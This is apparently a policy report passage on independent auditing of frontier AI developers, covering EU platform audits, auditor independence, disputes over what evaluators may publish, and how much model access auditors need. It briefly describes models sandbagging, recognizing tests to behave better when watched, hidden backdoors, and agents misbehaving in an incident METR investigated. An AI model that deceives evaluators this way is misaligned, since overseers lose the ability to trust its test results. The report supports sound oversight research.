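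FTI Consulting gave X less favorable opinions than other auditors gave their clients, including on duties the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO for the next round. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) argues that X did this instead of working on FTI's recommendations, and asks how seriously the Commission takes the audits. The Illinois Act would also let a developer replace its auditor after a bad report.

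According to *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (Scott, 2025), the Commission and national regulators spent much of 2025 studying the first round of risk assessments and audits to identify the most prominent and recurrent risks across the EU. It is less clear whether the audits have led to penalties. KPMG counted 15 investigations under the Act, which it attributes to answers the Commission received to its requests for information. Three had ended, two with binding commitments from the company and one with a fine. Audits may have prompted some of those requests, but KPMG's count doesn't show whether they did.

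The evidence on whether platforms improved is mixed. Google's *DSA Audit Report* (2025) for its Play store has a separate category for partial failures that the company has fixed, so auditors do track repairs. But KPMG found that in both rounds of audits, platforms struggled with the rules on transparency, terms and conditions, and reports of illegal content. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress in how platforms assess risks to elections and public debate, though it examined the platforms' own risk reports, not the audits. Two rounds are too few to tell slow improvement from none.

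Auditors in Europe found failures, which contradicts the strongest version of the audit-washing argument, that an auditor paid by the company will always pass it. The European experience better supports the critics who worry about discretion and consequences, because platforms helped define compliance and one of them replaced its critical auditor without any obvious penalty. Illinois gives the audited company even more influence over the standard, because much of what an auditor will check is the developer's own framework.

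### How AI companies respond to outside findings

Developers don't have to publish a response when an outside evaluator finds a problem with a frontier model. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors (Belfer Center, November 2026), looks for public evidence that companies respond anyway.

The researchers started with 449 reports on frontier models, published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and described what might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. Of those 211, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

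For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found no such response for 154 findings, or 86%.

The 86% counted as having no response may include dangers that companies addressed. A developer that read a report, fixed the problem and announced only "improved safeguards" would count as not having responded. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes have found problems that developers then fixed, and some of that work happens in private before a model's release. Evaluators' contracts can also prevent them from publishing what they found. The study covers published findings, so it could easily miss the cases in which a company and an evaluator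 cooperated best.

Other limits could make the companies look too good. A documented safeguard counts as a response even if no one has tested whether it works. The sample also depends on what outsiders chose to study and were able to test, so the Belfer Center's count leaves out problems they never had a chance to find. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 of the documents that developers publish with new models, and found that 68% were internal.

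The study is much stronger evidence about what the public can verify. If a developer fixes a problem but doesn't say so, customers can't tell that developer apart from one that did nothing. The next evaluator may waste time on a weakness that no longer exists, or assume that a remaining one has been fixed. Outsiders are in roughly this position for 86% of the significant findings.

Governments did little to fill the gap. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

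These were mostly voluntary evaluations, so the results support the view that voluntary scrutiny is not enough. They don't show that requiring companies to hire an auditor would solve the problem. The evaluators in the sample had already found the hazards, but the companies had no obligation to respond. The Belfer Center researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and concluded that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up.

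The Illinois Act provides for access but doesn't require the company to answer each finding or explain what it has fixed. The FRONTIER Act would require answers to adequacy assessments, but only from the largest developers.

Researchers could use Europe's implementation reports to test whether such a duty helps. For each negative opinion in the 2024 platform audits, they could check what the company promised to do and whether the 2025 auditor found the problem again. If most of the problems were gone, that would be the best evidence so far for requiring developers to respond to the Illinois audits.

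## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and who controls the report

Under European law, as under the Illinois Act, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so X could replace the auditor that had criticized it. This auditee-pays model spares taxpayers the cost of audits, but it gives auditors a reason to please the companies they audit.

Some of the best-known evaluators of frontier AI take no fees from developers but still depend on them for access to models and records, which a developer can refuse next time. METR accepts no payment from developers beyond free or cheap use of their products, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI for its current assessment. Changing who pays would do little to reduce this dependence unless someone other than the developer also decided which evaluators get access.

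### How auditors lose their independence

An auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient even if nobody offers a bribe. Suppose an auditing firm makes a profit of $300,000 a year from one developer and hopes to keep the contract for five more years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points, writing it would cost the firm $600,000 on average (0.4 × 5 × $300,000). A lenient report might be exposed, but if the chance of that is only 5%, exposure would have to cost the firm more than $12 million to outweigh the lost business. A global accounting firm could lose that much in a scandal, but a small evaluation company doesn't have $12 million to lose.

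The Illinois Act forbids fees that depend on the audit's result, which protects the auditor's payment for the current year but not for the next five years.

A company can also shop for a lenient auditor before it signs a contract. It can read each candidate's past reports and ask how each would approach the work. If four out of five auditors are strict, the company can hire the fifth, so the honesty of most auditors offers little protection.

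Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, describe other ways assessors can lose their independence. Many assessors are small organizations that could come to rely on one company's contracts. Some of their staff used to work at AI companies and may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope to work for a company they are assessing. It is unclear whether the Illinois ban on financial interests covers shares that an auditor's employee earned in an earlier job.

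Both companies' embedded programs show how easily such ties arise. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release addressed the possible conflict. Enron's auditor similarly did other business with its client. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information relayed by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down, which counts in its favor, but an assessor's owners still have a lot to gain from a good relationship with a potential buyer.

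Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR has disclosed that it shares a research center with some AI company staff, and that people directly involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British consultancy that assesses safety-critical systems, told NPR that anyone with enough expertise will probably have met the people under assessment. Barring everyone who has a friend at a frontier developer might rule out most of the people who could do the audits.

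The need for access can influence a report even when no money changes hands. METR has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models gives it an incentive to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research told readers that they had edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, Reuters reported. They stood by the findings and said that, apart from redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

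Two careful organizations considered how a company might react, even though it was not paying them. A team with a legal right to investigate would have had less reason to consider the company's reaction. This does not show that the report was wrong.

A forum post, *why ai evaluation regimes are bad*, argues that evaluation groups' incentives sometimes lead them to side with AI companies against regulation. The public record gives this only limited support. Staff of several such groups helped write *Frontier AI Auditing*, which calls for much more scrutiny than companies accept today, though not for a general mandate.

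### The rating agencies and the 2008 crisis

Critics of having AI developers pay their own auditors most often cite the credit-rating agencies. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits risk repeating the mistakes of bond rating, where bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted.

A rating agency grades a bond by how likely investors are to get their money back, and AAA is usually the top grade. Until about 1970 the agencies sold their ratings to investors, but then they began charging the bonds' issuers instead. In the 2000s, banks bundled thousands of home loans, many of them to people with poor credit, into securities and hired Moody's, Standard & Poor's or Fitch to rate them. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and then hire the one whose view was most favorable. An agency that lost the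 contract earned little or nothing.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated AAA in 2006. The commission called the three major credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown".

The resemblance to AI audits is real. In both cases a private expert vouches for something that outsiders cannot easily inspect, only a few experts are qualified, and the company with the most to gain chooses among them. But there are several differences, and some of them make the Illinois arrangement look better:

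- Financial regulators had built ratings into their rules, so a AAA grade let banks and pension funds hold a security that they would otherwise have avoided or held in smaller amounts. A good audit report brings an Illinois developer no such legal benefit.
- Banks issued new securities constantly and could take their business elsewhere within weeks. A developer needs one statutory audit a year.
- An agency's fee often depended on the bank accepting its rating, an arrangement that Illinois prohibits.

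The first difference could disappear if insurers and government buyers come to rely on audits, as Brundage and colleagues want. The more a favorable report is worth to companies, the harder they will press for one.

Frontier AI auditing could be worse than credit rating in two other respects. A large AI developer might supply half of a small auditor's income, whereas the rating agencies had many clients. A bad rating of mortgage debt becomes obvious within a few years, when homeowners stop paying, but a developer with poor safeguards may go a long time without a catastrophe, so an auditor that passed it could keep a good reputation.

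The agencies also made honest mistakes. Their statistical models badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. An agency that investors paid would have had less reason to inflate its grades, but with the same models it would still have given AAA to many bad securities. A different way of paying AI auditors could also reduce bias, but it would not improve a poor test of an AI model.

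### A randomized trial in Gujarat

The crisis cannot show how much of the failure was due to who paid. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment with factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat already required highly polluting factories to undergo yearly outside audits, and each factory chose and paid its auditor. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the economists took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. The rest continued as before. The new system made four changes:

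1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
3. Separate teams returned to a random sample of factories and measured the pollution again.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

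Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than the auditors' character.

The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters cut the most. The factories presumably expected the regulator to act on truthful reports.

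Such a package could work on the hypothetical firm that stood to lose $600,000. Random assignment would remove that loss, because a harsh report would no longer affect the firm's future business. Repeat measurements would raise the chance of exposure well above 5%. The economists introduced most of the changes together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. A legislature that copied only the central fund could not count on the same 80% improvement.

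### What would carry over to frontier AI

Frontier AI has far fewer clients and auditors than Gujarat had. Suppose six developers need an annual audit and four firms can do it. If a public body assigns the audits by lot, each firm will average 1.5 a year regardless of what it reported the year before. The main benefit of random assignment therefore doesn't require a large market.

Keeping enough firms in the draw is difficult. If two of the four have business ties to a developer and a third has no specialist in biological weapons, the body has only one firm left to assign. The developer then knows in advance which firm will audit it, and that firm knows that nobody can easily replace it.

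AI companies have discussed a safeguard that could make evaluators more dependent on a single client. According to Reuters, the companies want to prevent leaks of trade secrets, and one idea is to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The concern is reasonable, since evaluators could learn things that a rival would pay a great deal for. But if the bar applied to whole organizations, each could have only one client at a time, and losing that client would do far more damage than losing one of six. Applying the bar to individual staff would protect most of the same secrets and leave the organization less dependent.

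The repeat checks would carry over well to compliance audits. If an auditor sampled 60 permissions to use the systems that store a model's weights, a second team could sample 60 more and compare the error rates. The second team could also rerun some tests on a saved copy of the same model. Each check would take up time from the same scarce specialists who do the audits, but rechecking a random tenth of the work might be enough to make carelessness risky.

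In an adequacy assessment, two honest experts could disagree about whether safeguards keep risk acceptably low, and no measurement could settle the disagreement. A second opinion would still be useful, but it would be hard to base the first team's pay on accuracy when no one knows the right answer.

The Gujarat factories were legally required to admit an auditor. In a voluntary system, a developer that is assigned a strict auditor can decline the audit. Random assignment is therefore much more useful alongside a mandate than in place of one.

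### The negotiations over publication in autumn 2026

Choosing the auditor and deciding what it may publish are both ways to influence a report. In the autumn of 2026, developers and evaluators argued in public and in private over what auditors may publish.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". That month, more than 200 researchers and evaluators published their own minimum conditions in an open letter. They asked developers to use evaluators who have full editorial control, disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and are protected from retaliation. They also wanted each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff, according to Jefferson Public Radio.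 The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and the head of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI.

The demand for several evaluators is less familiar than the demand for editorial control, but it may be just as important. If a company has only one evaluator, it can quietly drop that evaluator for being critical. If three groups are evaluating the same systems, dropping one is more noticeable, and the other two may still report the same problem.

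On October 13, Reuters reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that the companies were still asking for strict editorial control on October 5. By October 8, according to one of them, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. These sources were anonymous, and both companies disputed parts of the account:

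- Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. Evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the two sides got to know each other.
- OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its usual practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

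Neither reply rules out substantial company control over the report. Anthropic's approval right applies to newcomers, who have the least bargaining power. OpenAI would give up the right to approve the text but keep the right to remove parts of it, and the facts a company considers most secret can also be those that best show how dangerous a model is.

OpenAI had also used stricter terms a few months earlier. METR and Redwood tested its monitoring system in July and August and gave the company a 61-page report, but they agreed to publish only a broad summary, CNA reported. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted, although some earlier evaluations had allowed this. They said they expected more transparency in future.

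The agreements that followed were better in this respect.

| Assessment | What the company can withhold | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive details within the summary | Could not independently disclose redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Narrowly defined confidential details | Which important evidence was redacted, and any objection to the redactions |
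| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavorable; what employees say, unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | How redactions or a refused attestation limit the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Intellectual property and other nonpublic information; all results on models used only internally | Whether the restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

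An evaluator's right to describe a redaction gives the company some reason to limit its redactions, but only if the evaluator is willing to complain. Readers may be more alarmed by the statement "we found evidence we cannot share, and it changed our conclusion" than by the evidence itself.

Transluce accepted the most serious restriction, which concerns models a company uses only internally. It is serious because those models may be the company's most capable and least protected. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can question management. Transluce can also take disagreements about access and redactions to the committee. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the public would have to trust it to act.

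Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can approve the members of some assessment teams and choose which employees they speak to. A company has good reasons to screen outsiders for security risks and conflicts of interest, but it can use the same power to keep out someone it expects to be difficult, and it has no obligation to explain its decision to anyone outside. A neutral body could hear the company's objections to an assessor, as a court does when a lawyer challenges a juror.

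Google used a different arrangement when the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested its Gemini model. Encryption hid AVERI's questions from Google and Google's weights from AVERI. AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The test showed a promising way to protect both sides' secrets, but outsiders learned almost nothing about whether Gemini was safe. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, instead recommends that evaluators disclose as much as possible, including enough for others to repeat the evaluation where feasible.

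### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company can also influence a report if its staff are afraid to talk to the evaluator. Around the time of the negotiations, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. Balesni said the company told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property.

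OpenAI gave a different account, saying that the three researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it remained committed to outside evaluation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI accused them of sharing confidential information with a third-party safety organization and said their misconduct went beyond that.

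Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but either way OpenAI's remaining employees have reason to be careful, because they have seen colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving contact with evaluators. The terms of the November pilots may add to their caution. If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee would still find it difficult to report a problem to assessors without their manager's knowledge.

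A law could state that employees may give confidential information to the company's statutory auditor. Staff would then know they were allowed to speak, and companies could still punish anyone who passed the same information to a competitor.

### Comparing the remedies

No single proposal deals with all of these pressures.

| Remedy | What it would help with | Costs and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of ties and payments | Readers can treat a report with suitable caution | Very cheap, but the ties remain |
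| Cooling-off periods and rotation | Evaluators hoping for jobs; auditors growing too close to a client | Reduces a small pool of experts; each new team has to learn the company's systems |
| Pooled fund that selects and pays assessors | Shopping for a lenient auditor; dependence on one company's fees | Companies can leave a voluntary fund; somebody neutral has to run it |
| Random or neutral assignment | Shopping; fear of losing the client | Needs several qualified auditors and a duty to admit whichever one is assigned |
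| Federal clearinghouse | Combines assignment, funding and accreditation | Needs an act of Congress; open to political pressure |
| Philanthropic or public money | Dependence on companies' fees | Unreliable budgets; evaluators still need the company's permission to enter |
| Outside review of redactions | The company's control of the report | The reviewer has to understand and protect trade secrets |

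Disclosure is worth having because it takes little effort. Readers know about METR's personal ties to AI companies only because METR disclosed them, and they still cannot tell whether those ties changed any of its reports. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A long cooling-off period would do more to discourage evaluators from seeking favor with a future employer, but it could also discourage good researchers from becoming evaluators.

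Koivula and Tlaie propose the most detailed version of a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set criteria for assessors, then select and pay them. Assessors would rotate after a set period and have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

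The sums are large compared with the cost of audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second assurance level would cost about $1 million, so even a $10 million contribution could pay for ten. The fund would be more likely to run short of qualified people than of money. Its weakness is that companies would join voluntarily, and Koivula and Tlaie also want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to start the fund by convening the Forum's founding members. A company that disliked the assessors could threaten to stop contributing, and the people running the fund might give in if they needed the money. A law requiring contributions would remove that threat.

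Anthropic has also endorsed the general idea of companies and governments pooling money to pay evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Its support makes a fund more likely, but how the fund would work matters more than agreement in principle. A company could readily accept a central fund if it could still veto the choice of evaluator.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Siegel-Singh, proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors and assign audits neutrally. It would also use money from an industry fee to help new auditors enter the market. This would address the shortage of auditors, without enough of whom neutral assignment would achieve little. Of these proposals, it is the closest to the Gujarat system because it changes both who selects the auditor and who pays.

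The clearinghouse's industry fee would be opt-in. As with a voluntary fund, the companies most in need of an audit could stay out, unless Congress combined the clearinghouse with a mandate like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

Garcia and Siegel-Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies and exposed them to more partisan influence. They conclude that private auditors should do the technical work under federal oversight. But the same partisan influence could lead a federal clearinghouse to favor lenient auditors, or to assign harsh ones to companies that had displeased the president. Assigning auditors by public lottery would limit that risk by giving officials less discretion, though they would still decide which auditors were eligible.

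Philanthropy already supports much of the field and allows groups such as METR to work without companies' fees. Koivula and Tlaie consider it too unpredictable and too small to support a whole auditing system. Donors may also have strong opinions about AI, so replacing company fees with donations doesn't guarantee neutrality. Public funding could be larger, but governments change their priorities, and an auditor that depends on a yearly grant may hesitate to embarrass officials who have praised a particular company.

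A legislature could reduce companies' control over the report at little cost. Illinois officials will receive only a copy redacted by the company. If the auditor sent them the full report directly, as the FRONTIER Act would require for adequacy assessments, they could check whether the redactions hid trade secrets or embarrassing findings. Illinois would have to store the reports securely and hire someone able to understand them.

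Neutral assignment would threaten companies' interests more directly, and it can be hard to enact, as it was for credit rating agencies. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate new mortgage-backed and similar securities, so that banks could no longer choose them. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in 2012 but never created the board, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds.

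## How much auditors must be allowed to see

Even an auditor chosen by public lottery could miss a danger that the developer hid. The Illinois Act entitles auditors to "all materials reasonably necessary" for their work, but nobody has yet had to decide what that includes. Each additional kind of access lets an auditor answer another question, but nearly every kind also exposes something that a thief or a rival could use.

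### What each kind of access can answer

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot give a novice serious help with a biological weapon.

An auditor could start by asking the model dangerous questions through the public interface, which exposes none of the company's secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats such black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor observes the system itself rather than a description of it. But if the model refuses to answer, the auditor can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or a safeguard stopped it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that query limits can also leave the auditor with too few answers to draw statistical conclusions.

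To keep refusals from blocking an auditor's tests, the developer can supply a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and switch off the classifiers, separate programs that filter questions and answers. The auditor then learns what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. But a dishonest auditor, or a thief with an auditor's password, could use the same version to plan an attack.

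Reasoning traces, the text that many models write before they answer, can show whether a model failed at a task or only pretended to. Much of what researchers know about sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, comes from reading these traces, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS. Developers guard the traces because a rival could use them to train its own model. IAPS warns that competition may also push developers toward models whose reasoning people cannot read, in which case a legal right to see the traces would be of little use.

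An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) can look for abilities that don't show up in its answers. The auditor can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to see how easily this brings out dangerous abilities. But the weights are among the developer's most valuable assets, and even partial access leaks information. Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it gave to possible next words.

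Training records show what the model had a chance to learn. If a company says it filtered out papers on dangerous pathogens, the auditor can check how many got through. The records also reveal the company's methods for selecting and cleaning data, which competitors could copy.

Thieves would want the helpful-only model, so the auditor also has to know how the company protects it. The company's security documents help show this, but they would be just as useful to a thief.

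Logs of internal deployment record what the model did when the company's own staff used it, perhaps months before release. An auditor can use them to check whether anyone asked the model about pathogens and whether the company's monitoring flagged the request. The same logs may reveal unreleased products and research plans.

Staff can tell an auditor whether the company really ran the tests its framework promised, and what happened when a result was bad. But they might also reveal unrelated secrets or put their jobs at risk. Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals, but such fear makes interviews less useful even if it is unfounded.

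### The case against relying on black-box access

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) made the first full argument that auditors need more than a model's answers. They argued that black-box tests do not reliably find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, or backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behavior. Access to the model's internals lets an auditor run stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see how the company had built and tested the model.

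Auditors can miss rare dangerous answers because they test far fewer prompts than the public sends. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one in every 100,000 prompts of a certain kind. An auditor who tries 10,000 such prompts has only about a 10% chance of seeing a dangerous answer (1 − 0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.095). If the public then sends the model 100 million of them, it will give about 1,000 dangerous answers. More testing would help catch these answers, but it might never find a backdoor, because the trigger could be a phrase no auditor would think to type.

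Some partial access makes testing much more efficient. Suppose a model gives the correct one-word answer to a dangerous question once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who asks 1,000 times still has about a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37). If the developer lets the auditor see the probability the model assigns to each word, the auditor can read the 0.1% directly.

The evidence since 2024 mostly supports Casper and colleagues. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers attacked or altered models' internals and found harmful behavior that questioning had missed. However, these were open models, whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed frontier model. The methods would probably work on closed models too, since those function in broadly the same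 way, but nobody has shown how much an outside auditor would find with them.

OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted part of the argument for greater access in practice. They gave the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safeguards, and details of the design and known vulnerabilities, so that the institutes could find weaknesses more accurately.

Apollo Research (2026) has since added another reason for white-box access. Some models can recognize tests and may behave better during them. A model that did this would look safe to auditors who saw only its answers.

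Deeper methods can mislead too. An auditor who fine-tunes a model on dangerous material may end up measuring what the fine-tuning taught it. A dangerous ability that appears only after an auditor alters the model's internals might be inaccessible to ordinary customers. Black-box tests are better for finding out what users can get from a model today, but an auditor needs the deeper methods to find out what could happen if the safeguards failed or someone stole the weights.

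### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, tried to turn the general demand for more access into something that companies and regulators could specify. They separate three things a developer can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. They then define three levels of access. (Brundage and colleagues' Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, which also depends on what the auditor does with the access.)

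| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries; reasoning traces; versions without safeguards and from earlier in training | Topics in the training data; the company's statements about its own tests; how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and the safety filters' responses | Adds the methods behind the company's tests, and the model's tools and settings | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
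| AL3 | Adds full access to the internals and to the safety filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and rules on employees' access | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps; releases that depend on the result |

Researchers who favor more access expect it to reduce both false negatives, where an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, and false positives, where an evaluator overstates a danger. For example, an evaluator with three days might report a serious risk after seeing a model produce a convincing recipe for a toxin. With three more weeks and the company's own test results, the evaluator might discover that the model always gets one essential step wrong. Companies therefore have a selfish reason to grant more access, since a false alarm could delay a release unnecessarily.

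Charnock and colleagues also use the levels to interpret European rules. The EU's code of practice tells companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative. They match these standards to AL1, AL2 and AL3, which makes AL1 the minimum under the code.

Charnock and colleagues take some of this directly from the code's text, such as its statement that 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and infer the rest. The code requires companies to give outsiders who monitor a model after its release the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with those versions' reasoning traces. Charnock and colleagues conclude that evaluators should get the same before release, because the risks and costs are similar. A company could reply that the drafters would have written this requirement into the code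 if they had intended it. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the code leaves room for disagreement, and that they could judge current practice only from public information.

Companies have often given evaluators less time than even AL1 calls for. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues warn that more of one kind of access generally can't make up for a shortage of another. An evaluator given a thousand pages of documentation won't have time to read them in a week, and one given the whole training set may still miss a backdoor that white-box tests would reveal.

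They are less clear about what separates the lower levels. They describe AL1 as leaving too little time to design new tests, but they give it the same 20-day minimum as AL2, and elsewhere they treat 20 days as enough to design them.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers today. An Illinois auditor could cite this when arguing about which materials are "reasonably necessary". But even AL3 would not be enough to audit a whole company, because they designed the levels for testing models for dangerous abilities, and none includes staff interviews or logs of internal use. An auditor with AL3 access could know a model's abilities in great detail and still not know whether the company had followed its own framework when it released the model.

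### Theft, trade secrets and evaluators with several clients

An evaluation group that kept several developers' secrets on its own computers would attract attackers, and would probably be easier to breach than the developers themselves. Attackers have already targeted METR, an evaluation group, which disclosed in August 2026 that they had stolen a key it used for access to public models and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

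Trade secrets can also leak without a theft. An evaluator who works with several companies might unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, perhaps by asking a question that reveals what a rival has tried. An evaluator who takes a job at a rival will still remember what they learned, whatever their contract says.

Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks, largely with methods that other industries already use:

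- To protect the weights, the company keeps them on its own servers. Evaluators study the model on the company's premises, or through an interface that lets them run certain white-box tests without copying it.
- To protect documents, evaluators read them in a secure room or use accounts that expire automatically. The company logs every file they open.
- To prevent leaks to rivals, evaluators sign confidentiality agreements and go through screening. The company can also divide the work so that each evaluator sees only what their own task requires.

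Newer techniques could reduce how much evaluators need to see. Secure enclaves are sealed computing environments where an evaluator can test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data. But these tools are still too inefficient and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

These safeguards protect model weights better than ideas, and some of them make the audit worse. For example, if the company strictly divides the work among auditors, the one who reads about a gap in the monitoring may not be the one who sees the logs that show where the gap mattered.

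Wider access also takes more of the company's engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues suggest following common standards, so that the company and the auditor have less to negotiate, and appointing one employee to coordinate the evaluation. A coordinator would save time but could steer the auditor toward certain colleagues and away from others.

Some researchers argue that the benefits of giving auditors wider access might outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often undergo outside assessments voluntarily. This doesn't follow, because a company that volunteers for a week of black-box testing has shown only that it finds that level of access worthwhile.

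Their stronger argument is that regulators already inspect banks and drug manufacturers under similar precautions. The trade-secret objection is a good reason not to send copies of a model to the auditor's office, but a much weaker reason to keep the auditor out of the developer's building, particularly now that Anthropic has let METR in with such broad access.

### What METR saw after the Hugging Face attack

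The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a detailed example of what wide but limited access can achieve. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and why. OpenAIـrequested the question of whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehavior.

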